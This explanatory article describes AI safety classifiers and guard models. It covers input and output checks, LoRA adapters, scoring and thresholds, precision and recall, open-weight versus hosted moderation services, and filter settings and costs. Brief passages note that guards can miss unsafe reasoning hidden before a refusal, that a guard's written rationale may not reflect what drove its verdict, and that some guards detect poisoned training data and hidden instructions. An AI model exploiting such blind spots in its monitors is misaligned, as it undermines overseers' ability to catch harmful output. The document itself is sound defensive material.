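# Open-Weight Safety Classifiers: Local Control, Reproducibility and Removable Safeguards

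## What is a safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a text or an image breaks a stated policy. News sites have used such models to sort readers' comments since at least 2017, and many chatbots now use one to check both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. A classifier used with a chatbot in this way is called a guard model. It is usually a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to return a verdict instead of conversation. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) credits Llama Guard, which researchers at Meta published in December 2023, with setting this pattern.

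Some guard models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, with or without the training data. One example is Shieldstral, from the French AI company Mistral. According to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, the company runs no service for the model, so users have to host it themselves. Other classifiers stay on their provider's servers, and customers send content there to be classified. This is called a hosted moderation service, and OpenAI has run one since 2022.

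The deployer, the organisation that builds a product on a model, has to choose which checks the product runs and what happens when one flags a problem. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how Inworld, a company that makes AI-driven virtual characters, used OpenAI's classifier to keep those characters suitable for their audiences. Inworld was the deployer and OpenAI the provider.

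### One message through a chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "How can I shoplift from a store without getting caught?" This example comes from NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*, the documentation for a guard model with four billion parameters. In a chatbot with the full set of checks, the message goes through an input check and then to the main model, whose answer goes through an output check.

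*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) lists four things that its classifier receives for each check: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's, the conversation itself, and the format for the reply. The classifier returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories that the message violates. NVIDIA's model labels the shoplifting question "harmful". In a slower mode, it first writes a sentence or two of reasoning, which places the question under illegal activity.

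That label has no effect unless the deployer's own software acts on it, by blocking the message, sending it to a human reviewer, logging it or letting it pass. For example, OpenAI lets developers request moderation results in the same call that generates an answer. It explains in its documentation that the main model "still generates normally" and that developers should check the results before showing anything to the user.

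If the deployer lets the question through, the main model receives it along with the deployer's instructions and any earlier conversation, but not the guard's categories or verdict unless the deployer adds them. In NVIDIA's example, the main model's reply is a refusal that describes shoplifting as illegal and unethical.

The output check then receives the question and the answer together, since many answers make no sense alone. NVIDIA's model labels the response "unharmful", so the question and the answer have opposite labels. A safe question can also get an unsafe answer. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo, which the classifier marks as unsafe under criminal planning. An input check alone would have missed it. Inan and colleagues therefore treat the two checks as separate tasks, and they write that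 the moderation tools available in 2023 did not distinguish them.

OpenAI warns that an output classifier can flag a refusal because it discusses the harmful subject, so a deployer who blocks every flagged answer will block some refusals too. When a chatbot displays its answer as the model writes it, OpenAI returns scores only after the answer is complete, when the user has already read most of it. If a model writes out intermediate reasoning, that text needs checking too. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test set for guard models, includes cases where the reasoning contained unsafe detail although the final answer was a refusal. A guard that receives only the question and the answer cannot detect the unsafe reasoning.

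### Trained-in refusals

The refusal in the shoplifting example came from the main model, not a classifier. Developers train chatbots to decline certain requests, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This produces a trained-in refusal, a tendency encoded in the main model's parameters. Such a refusal appears as ordinary text, without a category or score, and the deployer has no separate component to switch on or off.

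A guard model has its own parameters and runs beside the main model. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes guards as external layers that supplement internal training and monitor prompts and responses without necessarily altering the main model. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes alignment-based from moderation-based safety. It gives a practical reason for using moderation, which is that training the main model takes a lot of resources and requires developers to specify the harmful content in advance.

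The guard is separate from the main model, so deleting the call to the guard doesn't change what the main model refuses, and retraining the main model to refuse less doesn't change the guard's verdicts on the same text. The two also need separate tests, because a chatbot may refuse a dangerous request without its guard ever having run. OpenAI uses both together, and its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls the combination "defense in depth."

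Although a guard model is a language model, it does not necessarily refuse harmful requests itself. Inan and colleagues caution that Llama Guard can produce unethical or unsafe language if someone uses it as a chatbot, mainly because Meta never gave it safety training for chat.

### Categories, policies, scores and thresholds

A classifier's taxonomy is the fixed list of harm categories it learned to recognise. Llama Guard's has six: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. OpenAI's hosted classifier has thirteen, including "illicit", for which OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the example "how to shoplift". A name doesn't fully define a category, so each one also needs a rule for where its boundary lies. OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy counted "I will kill you" as violence,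 but Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concede in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that the same sentence may be unobjectionable in fiction.

A policy prompt is a set of written rules that the deployer gives the classifier at the time of use, either in place of a taxonomy or in addition to one. NVIDIA's example is a one-line rule that forbids the assistant to give investment advice or recommend stocks, and its sample violation tells the user to put half a portfolio into Bitcoin. None of Llama Guard's six categories covers this. NVIDIA's standard list of 22 categories has a closer match, "Unauthorized Advice", but the name doesn't specify which advice a particular product forbids.

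In the older method, as OpenAI explains it, people label thousands of examples according to a policy, and the classifier learns from the labels without receiving the policy text. Changing the policy then requires new training. With a policy prompt, the deployer edits a paragraph instead. Deployers want this because harm depends on the product. *Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of content that is appropriate in a cybersecurity research tool but could do serious damage on a mental health platform. Llama Guard combines the two methods. It learns a taxonomy in training but also takes the category list as part of its input, and deployers can rewrite that list.

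A score is a number that expresses how strongly the classifier's output points to a violation. Language models produce text in small units called tokens, and before each one they assign a value to every possible next token. Shieldstral receives a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and its software keeps only the values for "yes" and "no". If these are y and n, the score is

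s = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n))

which always falls between 0 and 1. Equal values give 0.5; a "yes" value one point higher gives about 0.73. Llama Guard's score comes from the probability of its first token, "safe" or "unsafe", by the same general idea. A hosted service may return one score per category, and OpenAI shows a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence.

The threshold is the score above which the deployer treats content as a violation. Shieldstral's default is 0.5, but a children's service might set it at 0.2. In Perspective, a comment-scoring tool from the Alphabet subsidiary Jigsaw, the website or even the individual reader could set the threshold, as Roberts (2017) reported in *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse*. When Roberts tested the tool, the harmless phrase "life's a bitch" got a very high toxicity score and a sarcastic remark built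 around a newer political insult got 4 per cent, so no single threshold would classify both correctly.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is harmless content that it flags, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. The standard measures count these mistakes. In an invented set of 10,000 messages, 100 break the policy. A classifier flags 179 messages, 80 correctly and 99 wrongly, and misses the other 20 violations.

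| Measure | What it gives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of harmless items that the classifier flags | 99 of 9,900, or 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are true violations | 80 of 179, or 45% |
| Recall | Share of violations that the classifier flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 57% |

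F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or only the most blatant case. Raising the threshold never increases recall or the false positive rate and usually improves precision, so a deployer who moves it is choosing between kinds of error. Wu and colleagues note that a high false positive rate means a lot of safe content is blocked, while a high false negative rate (100 per cent minus recall) exposes users to unsafe content.

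The table omits accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, because it misleads when violations are rare. The classifier in the example is right 98.8 per cent of the time, but one that flagged nothing would be right 99 per cent of the time. Violations can be far rarer in real traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04 per cent of the user prompts they sampled. When they audited their human labellers, agreement with the auditors could look excellent merely because nearly everything was harmless, so they switched to F1 on a selected sample.

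Precision also falls sharply when violations are rare. With the same 80 per cent recall and 1 per cent false positive rate, a classifier that screens a million messages, of which the same 0.04 per cent involve self-harm, finds 320 of the 400 real cases. It also flags almost 10,000 harmless messages, so only about 3 flags in 100 are correct. Test sets usually contain a much larger share of violations than live traffic does; in the one from Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent of the prompts are unsafe. Precision and F1 scores from such a set therefore do not carry over to a product. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better, provided the messages are similar.

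Researchers comparing classifiers also often report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision and recall across every threshold, with 1 as the best value. They can compute it only for a classifier that returns scores, so Inan and colleagues could not report it for GPT-4, which returned only labels.

### How the field got here

- February 2017: Jigsaw opened Perspective to outside websites, which could now get a toxicity score for a comment without a human moderator reading it, as Roberts reported.
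- August 2022: OpenAI launched its Moderation endpoint, which gave developers free use of classifiers derived from its GPT language models through a single call, in place of building their own (Markov and colleagues announced it).
- December 2023: Inan and colleagues released the weights of Llama Guard, so that deployers could run a language-model classifier themselves, train it further and change its categories.
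- April 2024: Ghosh and colleagues trained adapters for Llama Guard, small sets of extra parameters that work only together with the larger model, and made a strict and a lenient version that differed in how they treated ambiguous content.
- October 2025: OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models of 20 and 120 billion parameters that reason through whatever policy the developer writes and return that reasoning with the verdict.
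- June and August 2026: the guard in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), built on a four-billion-parameter model, and the three-billion-parameter one in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) brought written policies to small models that check images as well as text, a step beyond the text-only guard of similar size that NVIDIA had published in November 2025.

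## What is released when a guard model is published?

A developer who publishes a guard model may release a whole language model or only a small file that works with someone else's. A complete model has every parameter needed to process a text and return a verdict. An adapter has only the extra parameters that turn an existing model, called the base model, into a guard, so the deployer must get the base model separately. A classification head is even smaller. A language model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, and the head converts that list into a score. The language model is frozen, meaning its own parameters don't change when the head is trained.

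Releases vary greatly in size. Shieldstral is a complete model, and Mistral publishes all three billion parameters, which fit on one graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. NVIDIA's download page for *Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Permissive-1.0*, one of the company's Llama Guard adapters, offers a 162 MB parameter file, a 781-byte configuration file and a README. The download does not include the Llama Guard model that the adapter modifies, which has seven billion parameters, or about 14 GB at two bytes each. The simplest kind of head multiplies each number in the description by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If the description has 4,096 numbers, a head with one output has 4,097 parameters.

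### How low-rank adaptation works

NVIDIA's adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed at Microsoft to make fine-tuning cheaper. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, which are grids of numbers. At each step the model takes a list of numbers x that represents the text so far and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a new list, h = Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in W. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction instead:

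h = Wx + (α/r) × BAx

A and B are thin matrices. If x has 4,096 numbers and the rank r is 16, A reduces x to 16 numbers and B expands those back to 4,096. The model multiplies the result by the constant α/r and adds it to W's output. The rank limits how complicated this correction can be, because all of it has to pass through those 16 numbers. Hu and colleagues expected a low rank to usually be enough, because adapting a large model to one task seems to need only a simple change to each matrix.

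W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536, so the adapter adds 131,072 parameters, or about 0.8 per cent of the number in W. At rank 32 it would add twice as many.

Training starts with B set to zero, which makes the correction zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. The α/r factor keeps the correction at a similar size when a developer tries a different rank, which reduces the need to retune other training settings.

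After training, a developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the matrix W, storing W + (α/r)BA as one matrix of the original size. Merging makes the model as fast as a fully fine-tuned one, and subtracting (α/r)BA recovers W. Keeping adapters separate saves storage when there are many adapted versions. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 GB as one base with 100 adapters, compared with roughly 35 TB as complete models.

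A guard model trained with LoRA isn't always released as an adapter. Mistral fine-tuned Shieldstral with LoRA and then blended three sets of parameters into one: a version trained on public data, a version trained on generated examples of fine policy distinctions, and the original chat model. Deployers get a complete model, with no separate adapters.

### NVIDIA's adapters: Aegis and NemoGuard

Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA built the two Aegis adapters on Llama Guard. They trained each at rank 16 on 11,000 conversations that human annotators had sorted into NVIDIA's own categories. The "Needs Caution" category let annotators mark ambiguous content without having to call it unsafe. Both adapters used the same category list, but Ghosh and colleagues counted "Needs Caution" as unsafe when training the defensive adapter and as safe when training the permissive one.

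That one relabelling matters because ambiguous cases are common, making up 148 of the 1,199 conversations in NVIDIA's test set, or about one in eight. On that set the defensive adapter reached an F1 of 0.85 and the permissive one 0.76. On a test set published by OpenAI, the permissive adapter did better, with 0.77 against 0.68. But on each set the two adapters had almost the same AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold (0.941 for both on NVIDIA's, 0.844 and 0.847 on OpenAI's). They seem to rank content in much the same order and to differ mainly in their thresholds, so a deployer with access to the scores could probably get much of the same effect by moving the threshold on either one. *classifiers.aegis*, NVIDIA's documentation for a tool that filters large text collections, lists the defensive adapter as the default.

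Ghosh and colleagues also proposed using several guards at once. An algorithm picks one guard for each message, uses feedback to assign a loss to its verdict, and gradually favours the guards that do better. Over T messages and K guards, the algorithm's total expected loss exceeds that of the best single guard by at most an amount proportional to √(T log K). The average excess per message therefore shrinks as the number of messages grows. The guarantee only helps if someone, such as a compliance team, keeps supplying the feedback.

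NVIDIA trained its next adapter, NemoGuard, on a different kind of base, Meta's general chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It has since renamed the adapter Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2. The rank is again 16 and α is 32, so the model doubles the correction before adding it. The download listed in NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-content-safety* contains only an adapter folder and a README, so the deployer has to get the chat model from Meta's release.

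The base model affects what happens if the adapter fails to load. Without their adapters, Aegis is just Llama Guard, which is still a classifier but uses Meta's categories, while NemoGuard is an ordinary chat model. Because NemoGuard's prompt spells out the task, the categories and the reply format, that chat model might well return verdicts in the expected format, and a deployer who never checked could mistake them for the trained guard's.

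NemoGuard also handles borderline content differently from Aegis, whose users have to choose between two adapters. NVIDIA's published prompt for NemoGuard lists "Needs Caution" among the unsafe categories, and the model names the categories it finds, so a deployer can write software that allows messages whose only category is "Needs Caution".

NVIDIA does not always publish its guards as adapters. The sample code in *nemotron-3-content-safety*, NVIDIA's documentation for a newer guard, loads the guard in one step as a whole model of the Gemma 3 type. Gemma 3 is Google's open-weight model family.

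### One model that chats and judges

Running a guard beside a chatbot normally means keeping two language models in memory, which can be too much for a phone. In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) argued that this is wasteful because a chat model and its guard need much the same understanding of language. Their design, from Samsung's UK research institute, uses one chat model for both jobs.

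When a message arrives, the software switches the adapter on and sends the model's internal representation of the message to a guard head, which returns a harmfulness score. It then switches the adapter off so the model can write its answer through its normal output layer, and switches it on again to score that answer. The developers never merge the adapter into the chat model's weights, so switching it off restores the original model, and training the guard cannot make the chatbot worse. This design saves memory but not computation, because every check still takes a pass through the whole model.

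With Llama 3.1 8B as the chat model, the guard adds about 10 million parameters. Nearly all of them are in the adapter. The head has 15 outputs, one for safe or unsafe and one for each of 14 harm categories, which comes to some 61,000 parameters. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard, adds eight billion. Elesedy and colleagues compared them on 3,021 labelled question-and-answer pairs from a public dataset called BeaverTails:

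| Guard | Parameters added | AUPRC | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.1 8B | 10 million | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 3% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B, fine-tuned on BeaverTails | 8 billion | not given | not given | 0.85 | 10% |

The comparison in the first two rows favors LoRA-Guard because it had trained on other examples from BeaverTails and Llama Guard 3 had not. The fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 is the fairer comparison, although its developers split the data differently. LoRA-Guard's adapter roughly matches that model, which is 800 times its size.

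The results were weaker on unfamiliar data. LoRA-Guard's AUPRC came close to Llama Guard 3's on OpenAI's test set, but LoRA-Guard flagged considerably more harmless content. Elesedy and colleagues attribute this to BeaverTails, whose labellers were quick to call content unsafe. Every model they tested did poorly on ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations with a public chatbot. They also trained the head alone, without the adapter, and found that the adapter helped.

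The guard's adapter corrects one particular chat model, so a deployer who switches to another chat model needs to train a new guard for it.

### How the verdict is produced

Releases also differ in the form of the verdict, which determines what a deployer can do with it.

The most common form of output is a generated label, like Llama Guard's "safe" or "unsafe". NemoGuard returns a structured record with one rating for the user's message, one for the answer and a list of categories. The deployer's software has to parse this text, and sometimes it can't. NVIDIA's tool for running Aegis has an "unknown" label for these cases, and the company suggests saving the raw output if the label appears often. The deployer has to decide whether to let an "unknown" message through.

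A guard model that outputs only a label gives deployers no threshold to adjust, but with open weights they can compute a score from the token probabilities, as Elesedy and colleagues did for Llama Guard.

Shieldstral always works this way, returning its score after a single pass. Each request contains an instruction that sets the context and strictness, one yes/no question, and the content to be scored. A deployer who wants separate scores for ten kinds of harm therefore has to send ten requests.

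The method works only if the model answers the specific question it is given. A model that had only learned to spot alarming text would answer "yes" to all ten questions. *Shieldstral* describes how Mistral trained its model to avoid this. A language model rewrote harmless texts so that they violated one policy but not a closely related one. One rewritten text encourages someone to set a building on fire while people are asleep inside. The training data paired this text with a question about physical violence and the answer "yes", and with a question about a neighbouring category and the answer "no". About 4.4 million of Shieldstral's 54.1 million training samples came from this process.

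Other guards, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and NVIDIA's four-billion-parameter model, can write out their reasoning before the verdict. A library that runs the NVIDIA model strips the reasoning from the model's reply, according to Mozilla's documentation for the library, *Nemotron Content Safety*. A deployer who wants the reasoning for an audit should therefore check that it is saved.

Written reasoning helps a human reviewer, but it may not show what actually led to the verdict. Wu and colleagues asked 18 guard models, including the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, to quote the words that justified each judgement. The best model's safety judgements had an F1 between 84 and 88 per cent, depending on the kind of text, but the F1 for overlap between its quotations and the reference evidence was under 15 per cent. Part of that gap probably arises because guards usually learn to give labels, not quotations.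 Still, a fluent explanation doesn't prove that the verdict rests on the right passage.

The added head is the fastest form. Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes four complete guard models, of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, for AI agents that can use tools and run code. They are built to detect threats such as hidden instructions and attempts to steal data. The models can either write out an analysis for later review or use heads, which is faster. With heads, the model reads the text once and passes its internal representation at the last token to several small heads at the same time, one for each kind of threat. A check takes about 50 milliseconds. Going from 5 heads to 50,000 added only 9 milliseconds, because nearly all the time goes into reading the text, which happens once for all the heads.

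Ant Group's developers can add a new category by training one new head, without changing the model or the other heads. To test this approach further, they trained heads for their agent threats on a frozen Llama Guard 3, which Meta had not built to detect them. With the heads attached, it ranked first among the outside guards on all three of Ant Group's test sets. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that the heads raised its F1 score by 17.6 points on the main set of user requests and by single digits on the other two.

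Llama Guard's internal representations evidently contained information about these threats that its verdicts did not reflect. The size of the gain warrants some caution because Ant Group's pipeline generated both the training data and the main test set, although with different templates and with near-duplicates removed. The test set with the smaller gain was adapted from five outside collections, so it better indicates how such heads would perform on someone else's traffic.

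Heads can also sit on top of adapters. NVIDIA's Instruction Data Guard is a small network that runs on the Aegis adapter and returns a score from 0 to 1 for whether a training example has been poisoned to plant hidden behaviour in a model. To use it, a deployer needs the right versions of Meta's Llama Guard, the adapter and the network. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a multilingual moderation model, has heads that grade the severity of a violation on top of a model that only produces the internal description.

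### What an adapter depends on

An adapter is a list of corrections to a particular model, and it makes sense only with that model. NVIDIA requires Aegis users to request access to Llama Guard on Meta's page and supply an access token before the classifier will start, so Meta controls access to a part that NVIDIA's guard needs. Using the wrong base model may not cause an error. Llama Guard is a fine-tuned Llama 2 with matrices of the same shape, so the Aegis corrections would also fit plain Llama 2, but nobody has tested the verdicts that combination would produce.

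The prompt format matters too. Ghosh and colleagues replaced Llama Guard's categories with their own in the training prompt, so a deployer who sends Meta's original prompt is using the adapter outside the conditions it was trained in. Formats also differ between models. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells users to leave out the assistant's answer when checking a user's message, while NemoGuard takes both together and rates each. Surrounding software can also limit what is checked, as with NVIDIA's Aegis tool, which by default classifies only the first 6,000 characters of a document.

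Prompt instructions can change after the weights are published. NVIDIA updated the training prompt entry in the permissive Aegis adapter's README about three months after uploading the parameters. The defensive adapter's change history, shown in security company Protect AI's scan *nvidia / Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Defensive-1.0*, includes a "Fix to the prompt template" as well as deletions and new uploads of the adapter files. Two teams that both say they use the defensive adapter may therefore have run different files or prompts. Pinning exact versions avoids this only if the deployer pins the base model, the adapter and the prompt together.

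The base model's licence also applies. NVIDIA publishes the NemoGuard adapter under its own licence and points users to Meta's licence for Llama 3.1.

### What stays unpublished

A guard model's weights alone don't show which examples taught it where to draw the line between safe and unsafe content. Ghosh and colleagues built Aegis on Meta's Llama Guard without being able to inspect Llama Guard's training data, which they describe as proprietary. NVIDIA published the Aegis training conversations, so outsiders can check the examples used to train the adapter but not those used to train Llama Guard. When Mistral announced Shieldstral, it released the weights and a technical report explaining how it converted dozens of kinds of label into yes/no questions, but not the 54.1 million samples it assembled.

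Labelling rules matter as much as the examples, as LoRA-Guard's false alarms showed. Ghosh and colleagues published their annotation guidelines and gave each conversation to at least three annotators, who agreed about 74 per cent of the time. The annotators labelled each conversation as a whole, not the question and answer separately. For NemoGuard, people labelled overall safety, but the labels for the answers came from the combined judgements of three language models. NVIDIA explains this in its longer documentation, but the shorter page that accompanies the download leaves it out and refers readers to a paper.

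Developers also tend not to publish the policies they enforce on their own products. This omission is more obvious when a guard takes a policy prompt, because the guard has no fixed rules. Mistral's announcement gives sample questions, such as whether an image is safe to show to a minor, and leaves the policy to the deployer. These questions are a starting point but don't settle hard cases, such as whether a medical diagram or a news photograph is safe for a 12-year-old. Moderation teams write down those decisions over years of handling complaints, and model weights don't include them.

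## How does a hosted moderation service differ?

With a hosted moderation service, the provider keeps the model, the training data and the settings behind each verdict, and the customer gets no files.

### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

A developer can send OpenAI's moderation endpoint a text, an image of up to 20 MB, or both, but not audio. The endpoint runs omni-moderation, a classifier that OpenAI built on GPT-4o and launched in September 2024. According to OpenAI, the reply contains an overall verdict ("flagged" or not) and, for each of thirteen categories, a yes-or-no verdict, a score from 0 to 1, and a note of whether the score applies to the text, the image or both.

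The thirteen categories fall under six subjects: harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Only the three self-harm categories, the two violence categories and the general sexual content category work on images. An image sent without text always scores 0 in the other seven. A developer who treats a 0 for hate on such an image as a clean result will let hateful images through, because the classifier did not check for hate. The category for sexual content involving minors is also text-only. OpenAI tells developers never to send suspected child abuse images to the endpoint, and it offers approved organisations a separate classifier for them.

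OpenAI's 2024 launch announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, described the model's scores as calibrated. A calibrated score matches how often violations occur, so about 30 per cent of texts that score about 0.3 for harassment should break the harassment policy. This helps a deployer choose a threshold, but the match depends on the traffic. If violations are rarer in the deployer's product than in OpenAI's calibration data, fewer than 30 per cent of those texts will be violations. The scores are also based on OpenAI's policy, not the deployer's. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibrating.

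OpenAI does not return the cut-offs that produce the "flagged" verdict. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked whether a score of 50 per cent for sexual content meant pornography or "a woman in a short skirt". A reply proposed that OpenAI include the cut-off in its results. Deployers can ignore the verdict and apply their own thresholds to the scores, but ready-made software may not let them. *OpenAI Moderation*, part of Mozilla's documentation for its guardrail library, describes a tool that rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if any score exceeds a threshold, by default 0.5. Lowering the threshold makes the check stricter, but raising it cannot let through anything OpenAI flags.

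OpenAI's *omni-moderation* endpoint is free but rate-limited. OpenAI lists limits of 250 requests a minute and 5,000 a day on the free tier, and up to 5,000 a minute on the highest tier. Customers move up the tiers as they use and spend more on OpenAI's other services, so companies that already pay OpenAI get the highest limits.

Customers cannot fine-tune OpenAI's hosted moderation model, attach new heads to it or inspect its parameters. They also cannot give it a policy prompt to add a rule like NVIDIA's ban on investment advice. OpenAI publishes accuracy figures for each category but describes the training data only in general terms, as public web data, material from partners and users, expert labels and generated examples. An outsider can study the classifier only by sending it content and recording the scores.

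### Filters that come with a hosted model

OpenAI's endpoint is a standalone service that can check text from any source, including an open-weight chatbot or a comment section. It reports its results without blocking anything. Other filters come bundled with a hosted main model, and the provider's software blocks the content. When a filter in Google's Gemini API blocks a message or an answer, the deployer receives an error and no text, according to Google's *Safety settings*.

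Some moderation services can run either as part of a model call or on their own. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, hosts models from many companies through a service called Bedrock, and its Bedrock Guardrails can run as part of a call to one of those models. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a separate function that checks text without calling any model, so a deployer can use it with a chatbot that runs elsewhere. Google Cloud recommends its paid service, Model Armor, for applications on other companies' clouds too. OpenAI's option to request moderation scores along with a generated answer falls between a standalone service and a bundled filter, because it comes with a model call but blocks nothing.

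The three large cloud providers differ in how much of their bundled filtering a customer can change. The table draws on the settings Microsoft describes for its Foundry platform, on Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, and on AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

| Provider | What customers can adjust | How they switch it off | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
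| Microsoft | Severity threshold for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | They apply to Microsoft for approval | The four core filters on user messages and answers, unless Microsoft approves their removal |
| Google | Threshold for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content | No approval needed; the filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models | Protection against child sexual abuse material; on Google Cloud, also a filter for sensitive personal information |
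| AWS | Strength for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks | They set the strength to "None" or do not attach a guardrail | AWS's own abuse detection, including checks for child sexual abuse images |

A deployer who keeps the default settings gets very different filtering from each company. Microsoft assigns a default set of filters to every model. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default, citing the model's "inherent safety", which means it relies mainly on trained-in refusals. On Bedrock, there is no guardrail to adjust until the deployer creates one.

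Microsoft's approval process is an obstacle for some customers. Anyone can raise the thresholds so that the filters block only the most severe content, but Microsoft stated in late 2025 that only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and that it was not possible to become one at the time. On Microsoft's support forum, a customer complained that a filter had blocked a prompt even after the team redacted everything anyone might misread. The team regularly worked with such material, so it asked for an exemption. Bell, in *azure openai api content filtering problems* (2026), replied that Microsoft had turned down a similar application.

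On Google Cloud, the "off" setting stops the blocking but also stops returning scores. Another setting returns scores without blocking, which would suit deployers who want to apply their own thresholds, but Google does not offer it to all customers.

The names of the settings can also be misleading. On Bedrock, a "High" filter strength is the strictest, because it blocks content that the classifier considers harmful with high, medium or low confidence. In Microsoft's system, a "High" threshold is the most lenient, because it catches only the most severe content. Microsoft nevertheless labels that setting "Most restrictive", next to a description that shows the opposite. A deployer who copies the setting from one provider to the other would get nearly the reverse of what it intended, so it should send some test messages first.

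Providers also measure different things. The Gemini API blocks content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second sentence more severe. Google Cloud's version of the filters uses both likelihood and severity by default.

Some checks apply to every customer. AWS may block an image that appears to show child sexual abuse, keep it for review and report it to the authorities, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. When one company hosts another's model, both may impose filters. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes Google's own check for child sexual abuse images in requests to Anthropic's Claude models, separate from Anthropic's filters. AWS warns public-sector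 customers that model developers also restrict uses such as surveillance and predictive policing. Some of these restrictions are absolute, and others allow exceptions that only the developer can grant.

### Open guards on another company's servers

A deployer can also use an open-weight guard without running it. Groq, a chip and cloud company, offered the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard on its servers the day OpenAI released the model. According to Groq's *Day Zero Support for OpenAI Open Safety Model*, deployers can still use custom policies, read the model's written reasoning, and choose how much reasoning it does. AWS hosts both sizes of the model. The University of California San Diego runs the smaller one for its own developers, and the sample policy in its guide, Triton AI's *Safety and security*, flags requests for passwords and secret keys.

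This arrangement keeps several benefits of open weights. The deployer writes the rules and can read the model's reasoning. It can download the same model, test it privately and compare the results with the host's. If the host raises its prices or drops the model, the deployer can move to another host or to its own machines and keep the same policy prompt. A customer of OpenAI's endpoint can't do this, because only OpenAI can run omni-moderation.

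A deployer that uses a hosted service gives up control over the machine that runs the model. It sends its content to the host, which chooses the software and decides whether the deployer can add heads or fine-tune the model. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, argues that safety tools should "run where you run, governed by your policy". A guard hosted on Groq, for example, follows the deployer's policy but runs on Groq's computers.

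A host may retain less of the traffic sent to an open guard than to a closed model. On Bedrock, AWS stores traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days if its classifiers flag it, but it exempts both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard. Without the exemption, AWS would store a great deal of what deployers send to the guard, because guards are used to screen for harmful content.

### What a million checks cost

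Suppose a chatbot receives a million user messages a month, each 200 tokens long (about 800 characters), and the deployer checks each message once. With gpt-oss-safeguard, every request must also include the deployer's policy, which takes 800 tokens in this example. The model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and verdict per check, so a month of checks uses 1 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens.

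AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* gives prices for the hosted versions of gpt-oss-safeguard in AWS's US regions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) gives the price of its own content filters. AWS bills these filters by the text unit, a block of up to 1,000 characters, so a message within that limit counts as one unit.

| Option | Calculation | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Free | $0 |
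| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B on Bedrock | 1,000 × $0.07 + 200 × $0.20 | $110 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B on Groq | 1,000 × $0.075 + 200 × $0.30 | $135 |
| Bedrock Guardrails content filters | 1,000 × $0.15 | $150 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B on Bedrock | 1,000 × $0.15 + 200 × $0.60 | $270 |

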